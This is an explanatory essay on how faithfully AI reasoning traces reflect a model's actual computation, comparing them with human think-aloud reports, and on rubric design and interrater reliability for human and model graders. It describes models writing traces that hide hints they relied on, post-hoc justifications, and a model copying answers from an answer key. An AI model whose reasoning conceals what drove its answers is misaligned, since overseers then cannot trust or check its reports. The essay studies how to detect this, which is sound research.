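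Leighton, in *Freedom to think aloud*, suspects that people also distort their reports when the topic is controversial. For example, a student who thinks aloud in front of a professor about evidence on the COVID-19 vaccine has a reason to hide her view if she expects the professor to disapprove. Leighton cites a survey of about 58,000 American students in which about half felt uncomfortable disagreeing with a professor about a controversial political topic in a written assignment. Nobody had tested whether this discomfort changes what students say in think-aloud interviews.

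### How a trace compares with thinking aloud

A model writes its trace before its final answer, so the trace appears to meet the timing condition. A user who asks a chatbot afterwards why it gave an answer is in the same position as the researchers who questioned the shoppers, and should expect plausible reasons. But the order of the text in a trace may not match the order of the computation. A model may be almost certain to answer "C" as soon as it has processed the question, and still write ten lines of argument that end in C.

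**The model can use the trace as working memory.** A person thinking aloud holds an intermediate result, such as 315, in mind whether or not she says it. A model may need to write "315" down in order to use it, much as a child does when working through long multiplication on paper. This can make the trace better evidence of reasoning than speech, because later steps can depend directly on what is written.

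But it also means that writing the trace changes the process, which Ericsson and Simon wanted to avoid, so the trace is a poor guide to how the model answers when it responds immediately. The attention condition has no clear counterpart in models. A model does a great deal of computation for every word it writes, and nobody has a theory of which parts it will put into words that is as simple as Ericsson and Simon's theory for people. When a model recalls a fact in a single pass through the network, the trace may contain no steps for the same reason that you can't report how you added 3 and 4.

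**Training has shaped the trace.** Participants in a think-aloud study receive brief instructions and are not graded on how their thoughts sound. Models learn from human writing, including textbook solutions that leave out the author's false starts. Many then go through reinforcement learning, which favours any text that helps produce a correct answer, whether or not it describes the computation. A phrase such as "let me check this another way" may introduce a real check, or it may appear because worked solutions often contain such phrases. The trace may therefore reflect how people usually solve such problems rather than how the model solved this one, which comes close to breaking the fourth condition. Rewarding traces that look good would add a pressure similar to the one Leighton describes.

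Readers may see only a summary of the reasoning trace, because some companies hide the original and show a shorter version written by another model. Ericsson and Simon distinguished between saying a thought as it occurs, translating it into words, and selecting or interpreting it before reporting it. Reports of the last kind differ most from the original thought. A summary adds both selection and interpretation, and a different model does the selecting. If a summary doesn't mention something, the reader can't tell whether the original trace did. A summary might also make a bad step look sound, and a grader would then pass reasoning that the model never wrote.

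### Sound, faithful, both or neither

The shoppers' explanations might have been good reasons for buying stockings, but they were not why the shoppers preferred the pair on the right. A trace can likewise be sound without being faithful. Suppose a train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes, so it arrives at 17:15. In the bottom row of the table, the question also includes a note in which someone suggests an answer.

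| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model adds two hours to get 16:40, then 35 minutes, and answers 17:15. | The model treats an hour as 100 minutes, adds 14.40 and 2.35, and answers 16:75. |
| **Unfaithful** | The model takes 17:15 from the note, then writes the correct addition. | The model takes 18:15 from the note, then writes an addition that gains an hour along the way. |

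A grader who can tell the time can work out which column a trace belongs in, but not which row, because the two traces in the "sound" column could be word-for-word identical. To tell them apart, someone has to run the model again with a different note. If changing the note to 17:45 also changes the answer, the model was relying on the note.

Errors in a trace can suggest that it is unfaithful, but they don't prove it. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 2024 benchmark in which unsound traces with correct answers were common on hard problems, reaching 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics questions. Some of those models may have guessed the answer directly from the question, with little connection to the written steps. Others may have made errors that cancelled out, as in the water tank problem. In that case, the trace could be a faithful account of bad reasoning.

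### How researchers test faithfulness

In one test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint. The test is much like the stocking experiment, with the hint taking the place of a stocking's position on the table.

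Models often give different answers to the same question even without a hint, so the calculation should exclude switches that would have happened anyway. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, and 60 would have done so without the hint. The researcher can estimate the 60 by asking the original question twice. If 90 traces mention the hint as a reason for switching, the mention rate is 90 / 300, or 30%, without the correction, and 90 / 240, or 37.5%, with it. Published rates are therefore hard to compare unless the studies count switches in the same way.

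In the other main test, the researcher edits the trace and has the model continue from there to an answer. The researcher can change a detail, as in the example of turning four packs of pens into five, cut the trace short, or reword a step. If rewording a step without changing its meaning alters the answer, the model was using something other than what a reader would take the step to mean.

Nwadike and colleagues summarise how this research developed. In 2023, Turpin and others argued that a trace can be a justification after the fact, shaped by features of the prompt and by the conventions of written explanation. In the same year, Lanham and others paraphrased traces, cut them short and inserted errors, and found that answers could stay the same despite substantial changes. Both studies came before current reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" trace before they answer. In 2025,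 Chen and others raised similar concerns about these models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, as longer or more detailed traces were not necessarily more transparent.

Neither test is easy to interpret. If the model still gives the right price for the pens after the change to five packs, it may not have used the trace, or it may have used the trace and corrected the error, as a good student would. The researcher can only tell which by reading what the model wrote after the change. If the answer does change, the model used the altered step, but the trace may still omit other things that influenced the answer.

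Hint tests have a different weakness. According to Nwadike and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava argued in 2025 that many of these tests require a trace to mention every influence on the answer, and so treat an incomplete trace as if it played no part in producing the answer. Suppose a professor's remark in favour of C leads a model to write three arguments for C and only one for B, and those arguments lead it to choose C. The trace fails the hint test because it never mentions the professor, even though the model relied on the arguments it wrote. *Telling Just What We Know* makes nearly the same point about the shopper who compared the weave.

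Zaman and Srivastava also found that faithfulness can look much higher under other criteria, including ones that give the model more attempts. For example, if each trace independently has a 25% chance of mentioning a hint, the chance that at least one of ten mentions it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. This helps a researcher who can run the model ten times on every question, but a doctor or lawyer who reads only one trace still has a 75% chance of getting one that leaves out the hint.

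Developers can also try to make traces more faithful. Nwadike and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Swaroop and others that changes steps during training and pushes the model towards traces whose important steps affect the answer. It reportedly improved results on standard school mathematics problems too. Such training makes the model depend more on what it writes, but the model can depend on every step it writes and still leave out the professor's remark.

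### Evidence of thinking, or a record of it?

Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces are often unfaithful, but think discarding them for that reason would be a mistake. They want researchers to measure and improve faithfulness rather than assume it. Their case is strongest for problems that a model can't solve without writing steps down.

They describe reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results so far. Such a search can be too long for a single pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that, in an idealised setting, a model that may write *t* intermediate steps can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could complete in *t* steps.

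Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the question lists 300 swaps of the cups. A model that writes nothing before answering might do no better than guessing, which is right one time in five. If it is nearly always right when it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it is very likely using those positions to reach its answer. A researcher can confirm this by changing the position after swap 150 from cup 2 to cup 4, then checking whether the model's final answer matches where a ball under cup 4 would have ended up. If the question is the capital of France, the model can answer without a trace, so any steps it writes may be unnecessary. It therefore makes sense to test a model without a trace before treating the trace as evidence of how it solved a problem.

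The opposing view is that nobody should read a trace as a record of thought, even for the cups. A trace has to contain information the model can use, but it may be incomplete, and the model may not use each sentence as a human reader would understand it. The cups are also an unusually favourable case, because a correct trace is little more than a list of positions. A trace about whether to approve a loan could contain several reasonable arguments and still omit the applicant's postcode, even if the postcode determined the decision.

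The two views can be reconciled. Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports as data that a theory of the person's thinking has to explain, like response times or eye movements, and not as records of thought. By that standard, the sceptics are right not to read a single trace as a record of thought, and Nwadike and colleagues are right that traces are worth collecting and testing.

A developer who runs the check modelled on Norris and King's interviews should therefore also alter some of the traces to see whether the answers depend on them.

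Even an unreliable trace can be useful to a safety team. If a model writes, without prompting, that it found the answer key in a particular file and copied the third answer, the team can check the file. Ericsson and Simon gave the most weight to this kind of specific, unprompted report, because it is hard to explain unless the speaker used the information. The team learns much less from a trace that doesn't mention an answer key, since the model could have used the key without the trace showing it.

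## What should a rubric for reasoning say?

Graders can't score essays or reasoning traces consistently unless they know what to reward, which a rubric is meant to specify. Many American colleges use the *Critical Thinking VALUE Rubric*, which teams of teachers wrote for the Association of American Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) after examining individual campuses' existing rubrics.

### The VALUE rubric

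The rubric has five dimensions, each with four levels. AAC&U calls level 1 the benchmark, levels 2 and 3 milestones, and level 4 the capstone. Work that falls short of level 1 gets a zero.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of issues | States the issue without clarifying or describing it | States the issue clearly and gives readers everything they need to understand it |
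| Evidence | Repeats sources without interpreting them and treats experts' views as fact | Interprets sources well enough for a comprehensive analysis and questions experts thoroughly |
| Influence of context and assumptions | Is beginning to notice assumptions and contexts | Methodically analyses the student's own and other people's assumptions and weighs which contexts matter |
| Student's position | Takes a simplistic and obvious position | Takes an imaginative position that allows for complexity, admits its limits and draws on other views |
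| Conclusions and related outcomes | Connects the conclusion to only some of the information and oversimplifies the consequences | Draws logical conclusions and puts the evidence and perspectives in order of priority |

Suppose a student argues that a city should ban cars from its centre. She cites an engineer's forecast that pollution would fall by 30%, but notes that it is based on a smaller city. She also accepts an economist's view that shops would not suffer. At level 3 for evidence, experts' viewpoints are "subject to questioning", while at level 2 the student takes them "as mostly fact, with little questioning". This student questioned one of the two experts, so a careful reader could choose either level.

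The evidence row also covers how well she interprets her sources. If she interprets them superbly but questions none of them, she meets half the description of level 4 and half that of level 1, and the rubric has no rule for combining them. In the conclusions row, level 2 describes a conclusion that follows from the information because the student picked information to suit it. A grader who sees only the essay has to guess what she left out.

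Some of this vagueness is deliberate. AAC&U wrote the rubric for all subjects, so the same words have to suit nursing and philosophy, and it expects colleges to translate them into the language of their own courses. It also intends the rubric for evaluating learning across an institution, "not for grading". But vague wording can make grading less consistent. Jeong (2015), writing about language tests, cites research in which raters interpreted the same rubric differently. Most studies find that rubrics make graders more consistent, but having one does not guarantee consistency.

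### One score or several?

The VALUE rubric uses **analytic scoring**, in which the grader scores each quality separately. In **holistic scoring**, the grader gives one mark for the whole work. Holistic scoring is quicker, and it lets the grader give credit for a strength the rubric doesn't list. However, a single mark of 3 doesn't show whether the weakness was in the student's evidence or her conclusion.

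AI developers use both methods, sometimes with the same list of criteria. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, has a model grader answer yes or no to every item on a list, and the score is the percentage answered yes. *Prosa* contrasts this method with that of WildBench, an earlier benchmark in which the grader reads a checklist for guidance and then gives a single score from 1 to 10. Someone who disagrees with a Prosa score can find the item in dispute. A WildBench score doesn't show how the grader judged each item, so the grader may have ignored half the checklist without anyone noticing.

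With either method, graders may reward good prose when they mean to reward good thinking, as Enright and Powers suspected some professors of doing. *Assessing and teaching what we value* (Condon and Kelly-Riley, 2004) compared writing scores with critical thinking scores at Washington State University, which assessed the two separately. Classes whose teachers had used the university's critical thinking rubric showed better critical thinking, but the classes with better critical thinking had worse writing. Perhaps students write less smoothly when they take on harder ideas. A grader who gave one mark for the whole essay could easily have missed the improvement in thinking.

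Fluent prose is even weaker evidence of good thinking when the writer is a language model, because models write fluently whether or not their reasoning is sound. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, the small model GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer 40% of the time, worse than chance. The much stronger Gemini 3 Pro was right 57% of the time.

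A separate score for writing can help because it gives graders a place to record that an essay is well written, but they can still reward good prose in the other scores. The VALUE rubric has no row for style, for example, but a student needs to write well to state an issue "clearly" or make a position look "imaginative".

### Four criteria for traces

A rubric for essays doesn't transfer directly to a model's trace. Few mathematics problems call for an imaginative position, and a long trace may contain mistakes that a student would have deleted from an essay before handing it in. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria that researchers use for traces into four groups:

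- **Groundedness:** the step agrees with the question and any documents supplied with it.
- **Soundness:** the step is correct and follows from earlier steps, or at least doesn't contradict them.
- **Coherence:** earlier steps have supplied what this step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing explains where the 42 came from.
- **Utility:** the step helps to reach the correct answer.

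The list leaves out faithfulness, which graders can't judge by reading.

To see how the criteria work, take this question: 28 pupils and 4 teachers visit a museum, tickets cost £6 each, and the group gets £20 off the total. How much do they pay? A model writes:

1. 32 people are going.
2. 32 is a power of two.
3. 32 tickets at £6 each cost £182.
4. After the discount, that is £182 − £20 = £162.
5. Wait, 30 × 6 = 180 and 2 × 6 = 12, so the tickets cost £192.
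6. £192 − £20 = £172.

The answer of £172 is correct. Step 2 is unnecessary but harmless, and the model makes an error in step 3 that it abandons in step 5.

| Step | Grounded? | Sound? | Coherent? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Debatable | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Debatable |
| 4 | Yes | Debatable | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

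Every step is grounded, because the model never misreports the question. Step 4 would have failed this criterion if the model had taken off £25. Coherence is debatable in step 1, because the model doesn't show that 28 + 4 = 32. Most adults would not need to see the sum, but a teacher of seven-year-olds might insist on it. Lee and Hockenmaier call coherence more subjective than the other criteria, because there is no agreed standard for how much a trace may leave out.

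Whether step 3 is useful depends on the definition. It is not useful if a useful step must belong in a correct solution. But some researchers define a step's utility as the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, which they estimate by having a model continue from the step many times. Under that definition, step 3 gets a high score despite being wrong if the model nearly always corrects the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) deals with this by counting a continuation as a failure for the step if it reached the right answer only by correcting that step.

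### Does a corrected mistake count?

Step 4 is debatable because its subtraction is right but it starts from a wrong number. Researchers follow different rules for what comes after an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a trace as faulty from the first error onward, on the grounds that later steps inherit the mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) objects that this ignores useful corrections. Under its rules, a step that builds on an error is wrong, but one that corrects the error or makes a fresh and error-free start is right. The choice of rule has a large effect on the museum trace:

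| Rule for soundness | Steps that count as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Check only each step's own calculation | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Mark steps that build on an error as wrong, and corrections as right | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mark everything from the first error onward as wrong | 1, 2 | 2 of 6 |
| Leave out steps that the model abandoned | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 4 of 4 |

Two graders could agree about the trace and still score it 33% and 100%, so a rubric has to state how to treat mistakes that the model later corrects. The best rule depends on the purpose of the grading. A teacher who wants to know whether a student can solve the problem will usually ignore crossed-out working. A developer training a model to avoid slips may want to find the first slip. If the model is an agent that paid the museum £162 after step 4, the mistake matters even though the model corrected it later.

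A rubric can also give partial credit. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), three people scored each trace out of 10. They awarded up to seven points for covering the steps of a standard solution and three for the right answer, then deducted points for redundancy, lack of rigour and the first critical error on "the main line of reasoning". The error penalty is 1 − (*k* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the number of standard steps and *k* is the position of the error, so an earlier error leads to a larger deduction.

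Suppose the standard solution to the museum problem has three steps: count the people, price the tickets and subtract the discount. The trace covers all three and gets the right answer, which earns 10 points before penalties. If a grader decides the pricing error affected the main line, the penalty is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.7. If the grader decides the correction kept the error off the main line, there is no penalty. The wording allows both views, but the two scores differ by less than a point.

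Scoring against a standard solution can also penalize a different method that is just as good. A model could price the pupils' tickets at £168 and the teachers' at £24, then add them, without counting the people. A strict grader would find only two of the three standard steps and give this solution 7.7.

### When categories overlap

Developers often want to know how a model fails as well as how frequently. They define categories of failure, have a model grader sort the wrong answers into them, and report which category is most common. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) began as a study of this kind and ended up showing how badly this method can go wrong.

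Beesetty gave school-level mathematics problems in eleven languages to twelve models, which produced 2,316 usable results. The same model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded every response by comparing it with the reference answer and looking for evidence of several kinds of failure. In "compositional collapse", the model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are correct but a later error spoils the rest. A third category covered broken formatting, and a fourth covered all other failures.

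These definitions overlap. Suppose a model mentions the museum's discount, prices the tickets correctly and then answers £192. This is collapse, because the model dropped a discount it had mentioned, and also drift, because its reasoning started well and went wrong later. Of the 1,546 failures in the study, 50.1% showed evidence of more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift.

The sorting procedure allowed only one label per failure, so it tested the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. With collapse first, collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. When Beesetty tested drift first, drift became the most common in eleven of them. Across the six possible orders, collapse's share of the same failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Very weak models increased the overlap between categories, but even without the four models that scored below 10%,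 38.7% of failures showed more than one category.

Beesetty then asked native speakers of all eleven languages to judge 179 of the responses. They decided whether each answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Another native speaker of each language later judged the wrong answers again.

| Graders compared | Question | Responses | Cohen's kappa |
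|---|---|---|---|
| First native speakers and model grader | Is the answer correct? | 178 | 0.932 |
| First native speakers and model grader | Is it a collapse? | 142 | 0.093 |
| First and second native speakers | Is it a collapse? | 121 | 0.659 |
| Second native speakers and model grader with its original instructions | Is it a collapse? | 106 | 0.147 |
| Second native speakers and model grader with the human instructions | Is it a collapse? | 106 | 0.636 |

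The model grader and the first group of native speakers agreed almost perfectly about whether answers were right, but their agreement about collapse was close to chance. The model marked collapse in 56 responses where the native speakers did not, and they marked it in only 14 where the model did not. But the two groups of native speakers agreed with each other fairly well about collapse, and so did the model once it received their instructions, which suggests that collapse is not too vague to measure.

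The original instructions differed from those given to people in four ways. They counted a detail the model had "invented" as well as one it had noticed. They asked for evidence of every kind of failure, which may encourage a grader to find failures, whereas people answered a single yes-or-no question. They included no example, and they told the grader to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty can't say which difference mattered most. The two groups of people may also have agreed partly because they saw the same example, and the comparison leaves out responses that the second group or the grader marked as unclear.

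Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. In one problem, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The reference answer was still 89%, although the translated text supports 11%, so a model that solved the problem it was given appeared to have ignored the spots. Of 32 responses to the faulty translations, the model grader labeled 27 as collapse, the first native speakers labeled four and the second labeled eight.

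The study covers only eight types of problem, with one reviewer per language in each round, so other categories may be more reliable than collapse. The study's remedy is easy to adopt in any case. A rubric can let graders record every category that applies, and developers can then report how often each one occurs without ranking them.

### Does the rubric or the reference answer do the work?

The puppy problem shows how much grading depends on a correct reference answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) measured this by removing parts of the guidance given to the graders. Six versions of two fairly cheap models graded the same answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. With the official answer and the scoring criteria, the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.880. Removing the criteria made no measurable difference (0.888). When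 the official answer was removed too, the ICC fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by 7.4% of full marks.

Graders could partly make up for the missing official answer by working it out themselves. On a mathematics question, they separated good responses from bad ones as well as before. On questions where they needed the official answer to check a response, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size. A low ICC can therefore occur because graders give every response a similar score, as well as because they disagree more.

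Lin's title is misleading if a rubric means written criteria and score levels, because Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric. The experiment suggests that these graders needed the official answer much more than the criteria. But Lin never tested the criteria alone, so they might have helped when graders had no official answer. No human marked the responses either, so the study measures whether the models agreed with each other, not whether their grades were right.

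Critical thinking tests often have no official answer to give the grader. Three of Lin's questions asked for essays with no official answer, and the graders gave all six writers nearly the same marks, even though the rubric had 26 levels. Either the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart. For human graders, sample essays may be the nearest substitute for an official answer. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* found that raters' scores for children's texts varied less from one rater to another when the raters compared the texts with examples of known quality. A rubric for legal or medical traces could include a sample trace for each level.

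### Who should write the criteria?

Writing a rubric for every question takes time, so developers often have a model do it. Zhang and colleagues compared model-written rubrics with rubrics by people, who saw the user's request but not the answers. Two human graders and a Gemini model then used one kind of rubric or the other to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs.

| Grader | Correct choices with human-written rubric | Correct choices with Gemini-written rubric |
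|---|---|---|
| Human | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People grading with a poor rubric did worse than a model grading with a good one. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. A critical thinker would notice the missing rate first, and the human-written rubric required the answer to point it out and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the calculation, so it favoured an answer that made up a rate of 3% and penalised the one that noticed the rate was missing.

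The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose pairs for their difficulty. They also didn't ask people to choose without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the poor rubrics were worse than none. But in the larger experiment, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated, and reached 75% with two human-written items per question and 85% with eight.

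Even when the criteria are good, graders need to know how to combine them. One model grader noted that an answer lacked something the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. Another counted the items each answer met, although some items were essential. A rubric should mark which items are essential. It should also state whether the score is the share of items met or a pass given only when all are met. These two scores can differ as much as the step validity rate and the verified solution rate do.

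### What yes-or-no items gain and lose

Zhang and colleagues' human-written rubrics consist of yes-or-no items, as do many other recent ones. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study by Mallinar and others in which splitting broad rating scales into such items significantly improved agreement between raters.

Several other projects report high agreement between graders. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no items to grade AI agents' work on software. Human and model graders agreed with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the model, and when one model graded the same work twice, its two sets of grades agreed at 0.983. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, two people reached 0.82 with each other and 0.64 to 0.69 with a model. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied yes-or-no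 items to reasoning traces. Human and model judgments of whether a trace met an item agreed with a kappa of 0.76, and when both named the step involved, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

Broad scales don't always do worse. *FinTrace* (2026) had graders rate the work of financial agents from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logical progression, and the model's agreement with people ranged from 0.631 to 0.857. Those figures use a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, so they are not directly comparable. The number of levels can also matter. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that 0 to 5 usually produced the best agreement between people and models.

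Part of the gain from narrow items comes from avoiding difficult judgements. Raghavendra and colleagues removed any item that at least two of three experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive, and told the model grader not to form its own opinion of the work's quality. This is sensible if the remaining items cover what matters. But suppose AAC&U replaced its evidence row with the item "Does the student question at least one expert's view?" Graders would nearly always agree, but they would pass both the student who checked where the pollution forecast came from and one who wrote, "Some people doubt the engineer, but she is right."

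Medical educators have long debated this because they assess clinical skills with both checklists and overall ratings. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* studied 144 doctors who had taken an emergency care course. Their checklist scores correlated only 0.19 with ratings of overall performance, while scores on a broader nine-item scale correlated 0.85. The checklist was also unreliable, so narrow items don't guarantee agreement. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* adds that checklists often fail to show why someone did badly, though overall ratings are more open to bias.

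*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, provides evidence on the other side. Both methods distinguished experts from less experienced doctors, and the checklist was more reliable. But each checklist item had a five-point scale, which may explain why it did so well.

Narrow rubric items suit the parts of a trace that a grader can check, such as whether the final sum includes a museum discount. Graders should use a broader rating for how well a model weighs conflicting symptoms or judges a witness, preferably with sample traces for comparison. Developers who collect both kinds of score should report them separately. If a trace passes every item but experienced graders rate it poorly, someone should read it to find out what the items left out.

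## How far do trained human graders agree?

AAC&U published a study of its VALUE rubrics in 2012. College teachers using the critical thinking rubric agreed 36%, 64% or 89% of the time, depending on how the association measured agreement in the same set of scores.

The 44 teachers came from the humanities, the natural and social sciences, and professional subjects. Each worked alone online and used the rubric to score three pieces of student work, the first for practice. Teachers discussed their practice scores by phone with the project manager if those scores differed from the experts', but the group never discussed the rubric together.

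| How AAC&U counted the scores | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All five levels (0 to 4) kept separate | 36% | 0.29 |
| Two levels near the average merged | 64% | 0.52 |
| Three levels around the average merged | 89% | 0.83 |

To get 89%, AAC&U treated scores of 2, 3 and 4 as the same if the average was, say, 3.2. A teacher who gave the top score then "agreed" with one who put the work halfway up the scale. The kappas barely correct for this. Most of them fit a formula that treats every remaining category as equally likely by chance, although the merged category contains the most common scores. Two teachers who gave a 2, 3 or 4 to 94% of essays without reading them would also agree about 89% of the time. (By the same formula, 36% agreement gives a kappa of 0.20, so the published 0.29 may be a mistake.)

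*On Solid Ground*, AAC&U's 2017 report on a much larger project, gives more encouraging figures. Scorers spent two days together, mostly practising on examples of student work. About a fifth of the critical thinking samples had two scorers, whose reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.70 across the rubric's five rows. These figures appear to be values of Gwet's AC, which corrects for chance differently from Cohen's kappa. They are not percentages, so they do not show that agreement rose from 36% to nearly 70%. AAC&U also reports weighted agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 84% to 94% across three rubrics.

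### Why the same scores can look good or bad

Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argues that treating agreement between graders as a single concept is imprecise. Graders can give the same scores (consensus), or they can rank the work in the same order even though one is stricter (consistency). A measurement approach combines all the graders' scores to estimate the quality of the work, and can adjust for a strict grader. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients*, found that different reliability coefficients give different values for the same data.

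An invented example shows how large the differences can be. Two graders score 100 essays of similar quality from 0 to 4. Both give a 2 to 30 essays and a 3 to another 30. On the other 40, one gives a 2 and the other a 3, with each grader giving the higher score half the time. They then score another 100 essays, half of them weak and half strong. They agree just as often, but now choose between 0 and 1 for the weak essays and between 3 and 4 for the strong ones.

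| | Similar essays | Varied essays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement within one level | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted agreement (a one-level miss earns three-quarters credit) | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC, unweighted | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Gwet's AC, weighted | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | 0.20 | 0.92 |

For the similar essays, Cohen's method puts chance agreement at 50%, because each grader used two scores equally often. Gwet's method puts it at 12.5%, partly because the rubric offered five scores. The ICC compares the graders' disagreements with the differences between essays, so the same disagreements lower it much more when the essays are alike.

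The 90% figure is reassuring for a student who wants to know roughly what level she has reached, since the graders were never more than one level apart. But the ICC of 0.20 indicates that a teacher can learn very little from the grades about which of the similar essays are better. AAC&U's coefficients of 0.64 to 0.70 are therefore compatible with a much lower ICC. Weighted agreement also depends on how serious a one-level miss is judged to be, and AAC&U warns that the gaps between its levels may not be equal.

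### Strictness, halos and drift

Some disagreement is random, but graders also have habits that push their scores in a particular direction.

**Severity** is the tendency to mark strictly. If a strict grader reads one model's traces and a lenient grader reads another's, the difference between the models' scores may come entirely from the graders. A developer can avoid this problem by having every grader score some traces from every model.

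A **halo effect** occurs when a grader's opinion of one quality affects the scores for others. A grader who admires a student's choice of sources may also give the student top marks for examining assumptions, even if the student hardly examined any. If scores on supposedly separate rows of the rubric rise and fall together, a halo effect may be the cause. Graders can reduce the effect by scoring all the essays on one row before starting the next row.

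**Central tendency** is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Two graders who give nearly everything a 2 or a 3 will rarely differ by more than a point. Their weighted agreement will therefore look excellent, as it does for the similar essays in the table, but their scores will hardly separate good work from bad.

**Drift** is a change in a grader's standards over time. After reading fifty poor traces, a grader may think a mediocre one is good. Two graders can drift together, so comparing their scores may not reveal it. Large testing programmes mix in papers that already have agreed scores and check whether a grader's scores still match them.

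In a typical training session, graders score the same few pieces separately, then compare and explain their scores. This can settle what the rubric's words mean and show a grader that she never gives a 4. It is less likely to make everyone equally strict, and it can't keep graders attentive through two hundred traces. Similar training can also produce very different results, as happened at one American university.

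### Two panels with the same rubric

*The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability* (Szafran, 2017) describes a university that assessed its students' writing after introducing a new core curriculum. The university used a modified version of AAC&U's written communication rubric, not its critical thinking rubric. The modified rubric had five rows, including "content development" and "sources and evidence", each scored from 0 to 4.

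A panel of six teachers scored 113 pieces of student work on five rows of a rubric, with two teachers reading each piece independently. Another panel of six scored 132 pieces from other courses on the same five rows, plus a sixth for visual aids. Both panels had two training sessions of about two hours, in which they discussed the rubric and scored four practice papers.

| Average over the five shared rows | First panel | Second panel |
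|---|---|---|
| ICC from the original two graders | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| ICC the university reported | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Social scientists often treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable reliability, although a lower figure may be enough for an average over many students. On the row for audience, context and purpose, the first panel's two graders were within one level of each other on 84% of papers, but their ICC was only 0.09. Someone who saw only the 84% might have thought the scores were sound.

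For the shared rows, the second panel's graders differed by more than one level on 4% to 6% of papers, compared with 11% to 16% for the first panel. This suggests a real difference in how the panels graded. More variation among the second panel's papers would also raise its ICC, even if its graders disagreed just as much. But the two groups of students were similar in age, year, subject, test scores and grades, and each panel's papers came from about 20 courses.

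Szafran thinks the training is the best explanation. Members of the second panel recalled that some colleagues had defended their practice scores forcefully, which led to a productive discussion of the criteria. Members of the first panel remembered nothing remarkable about their discussions. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the panels' recollections. Forceful colleagues can also persuade a panel to adopt a bad standard, and the ICC would still rise.

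The case shows that a rubric's reliability can vary between uses. A developer that adopts a published rubric therefore can't rely on the published agreement figure and needs to measure agreement among its own graders on its own traces. Szafran recommends measuring agreement while training graders, and continuing the training until agreement on practice papers is acceptable. If it never becomes acceptable, the rubric may need to change.

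### How adjudication inflated the figures

The university reported 0.67 for the first panel, more than twice the true figure, because of the way it used a third grader. When the first two teachers differed by more than one level on a row, a third teacher scored it to settle the disagreement, a practice called adjudication. The university usually discarded the score furthest from the others and averaged the remaining two, but it averaged all three if the third score was within one level of both the others. It then calculated the ICC from the scores that were left.

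Suppose the original graders give a paper a 1 and a 4, and the third grader gives it a 3. The university discards the 1, and a gap of three levels becomes a gap of one. The procedure removes the largest disagreements before anyone measures agreement. This inflates the agreement figure most when the original agreement is worst, which is why the first panel's figure rose so much more than the second's.

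Szafran tested how much agreement the procedure could produce by itself. He generated 113 pairs of random whole numbers from 0 to 4, with the same average and spread as the teachers' scores. Whenever a pair differed by more than one, he generated a third number and discarded the outlier. Over ten runs, the average ICC was 0.64, which made the random numbers appear almost as reliable as the university's published scores.

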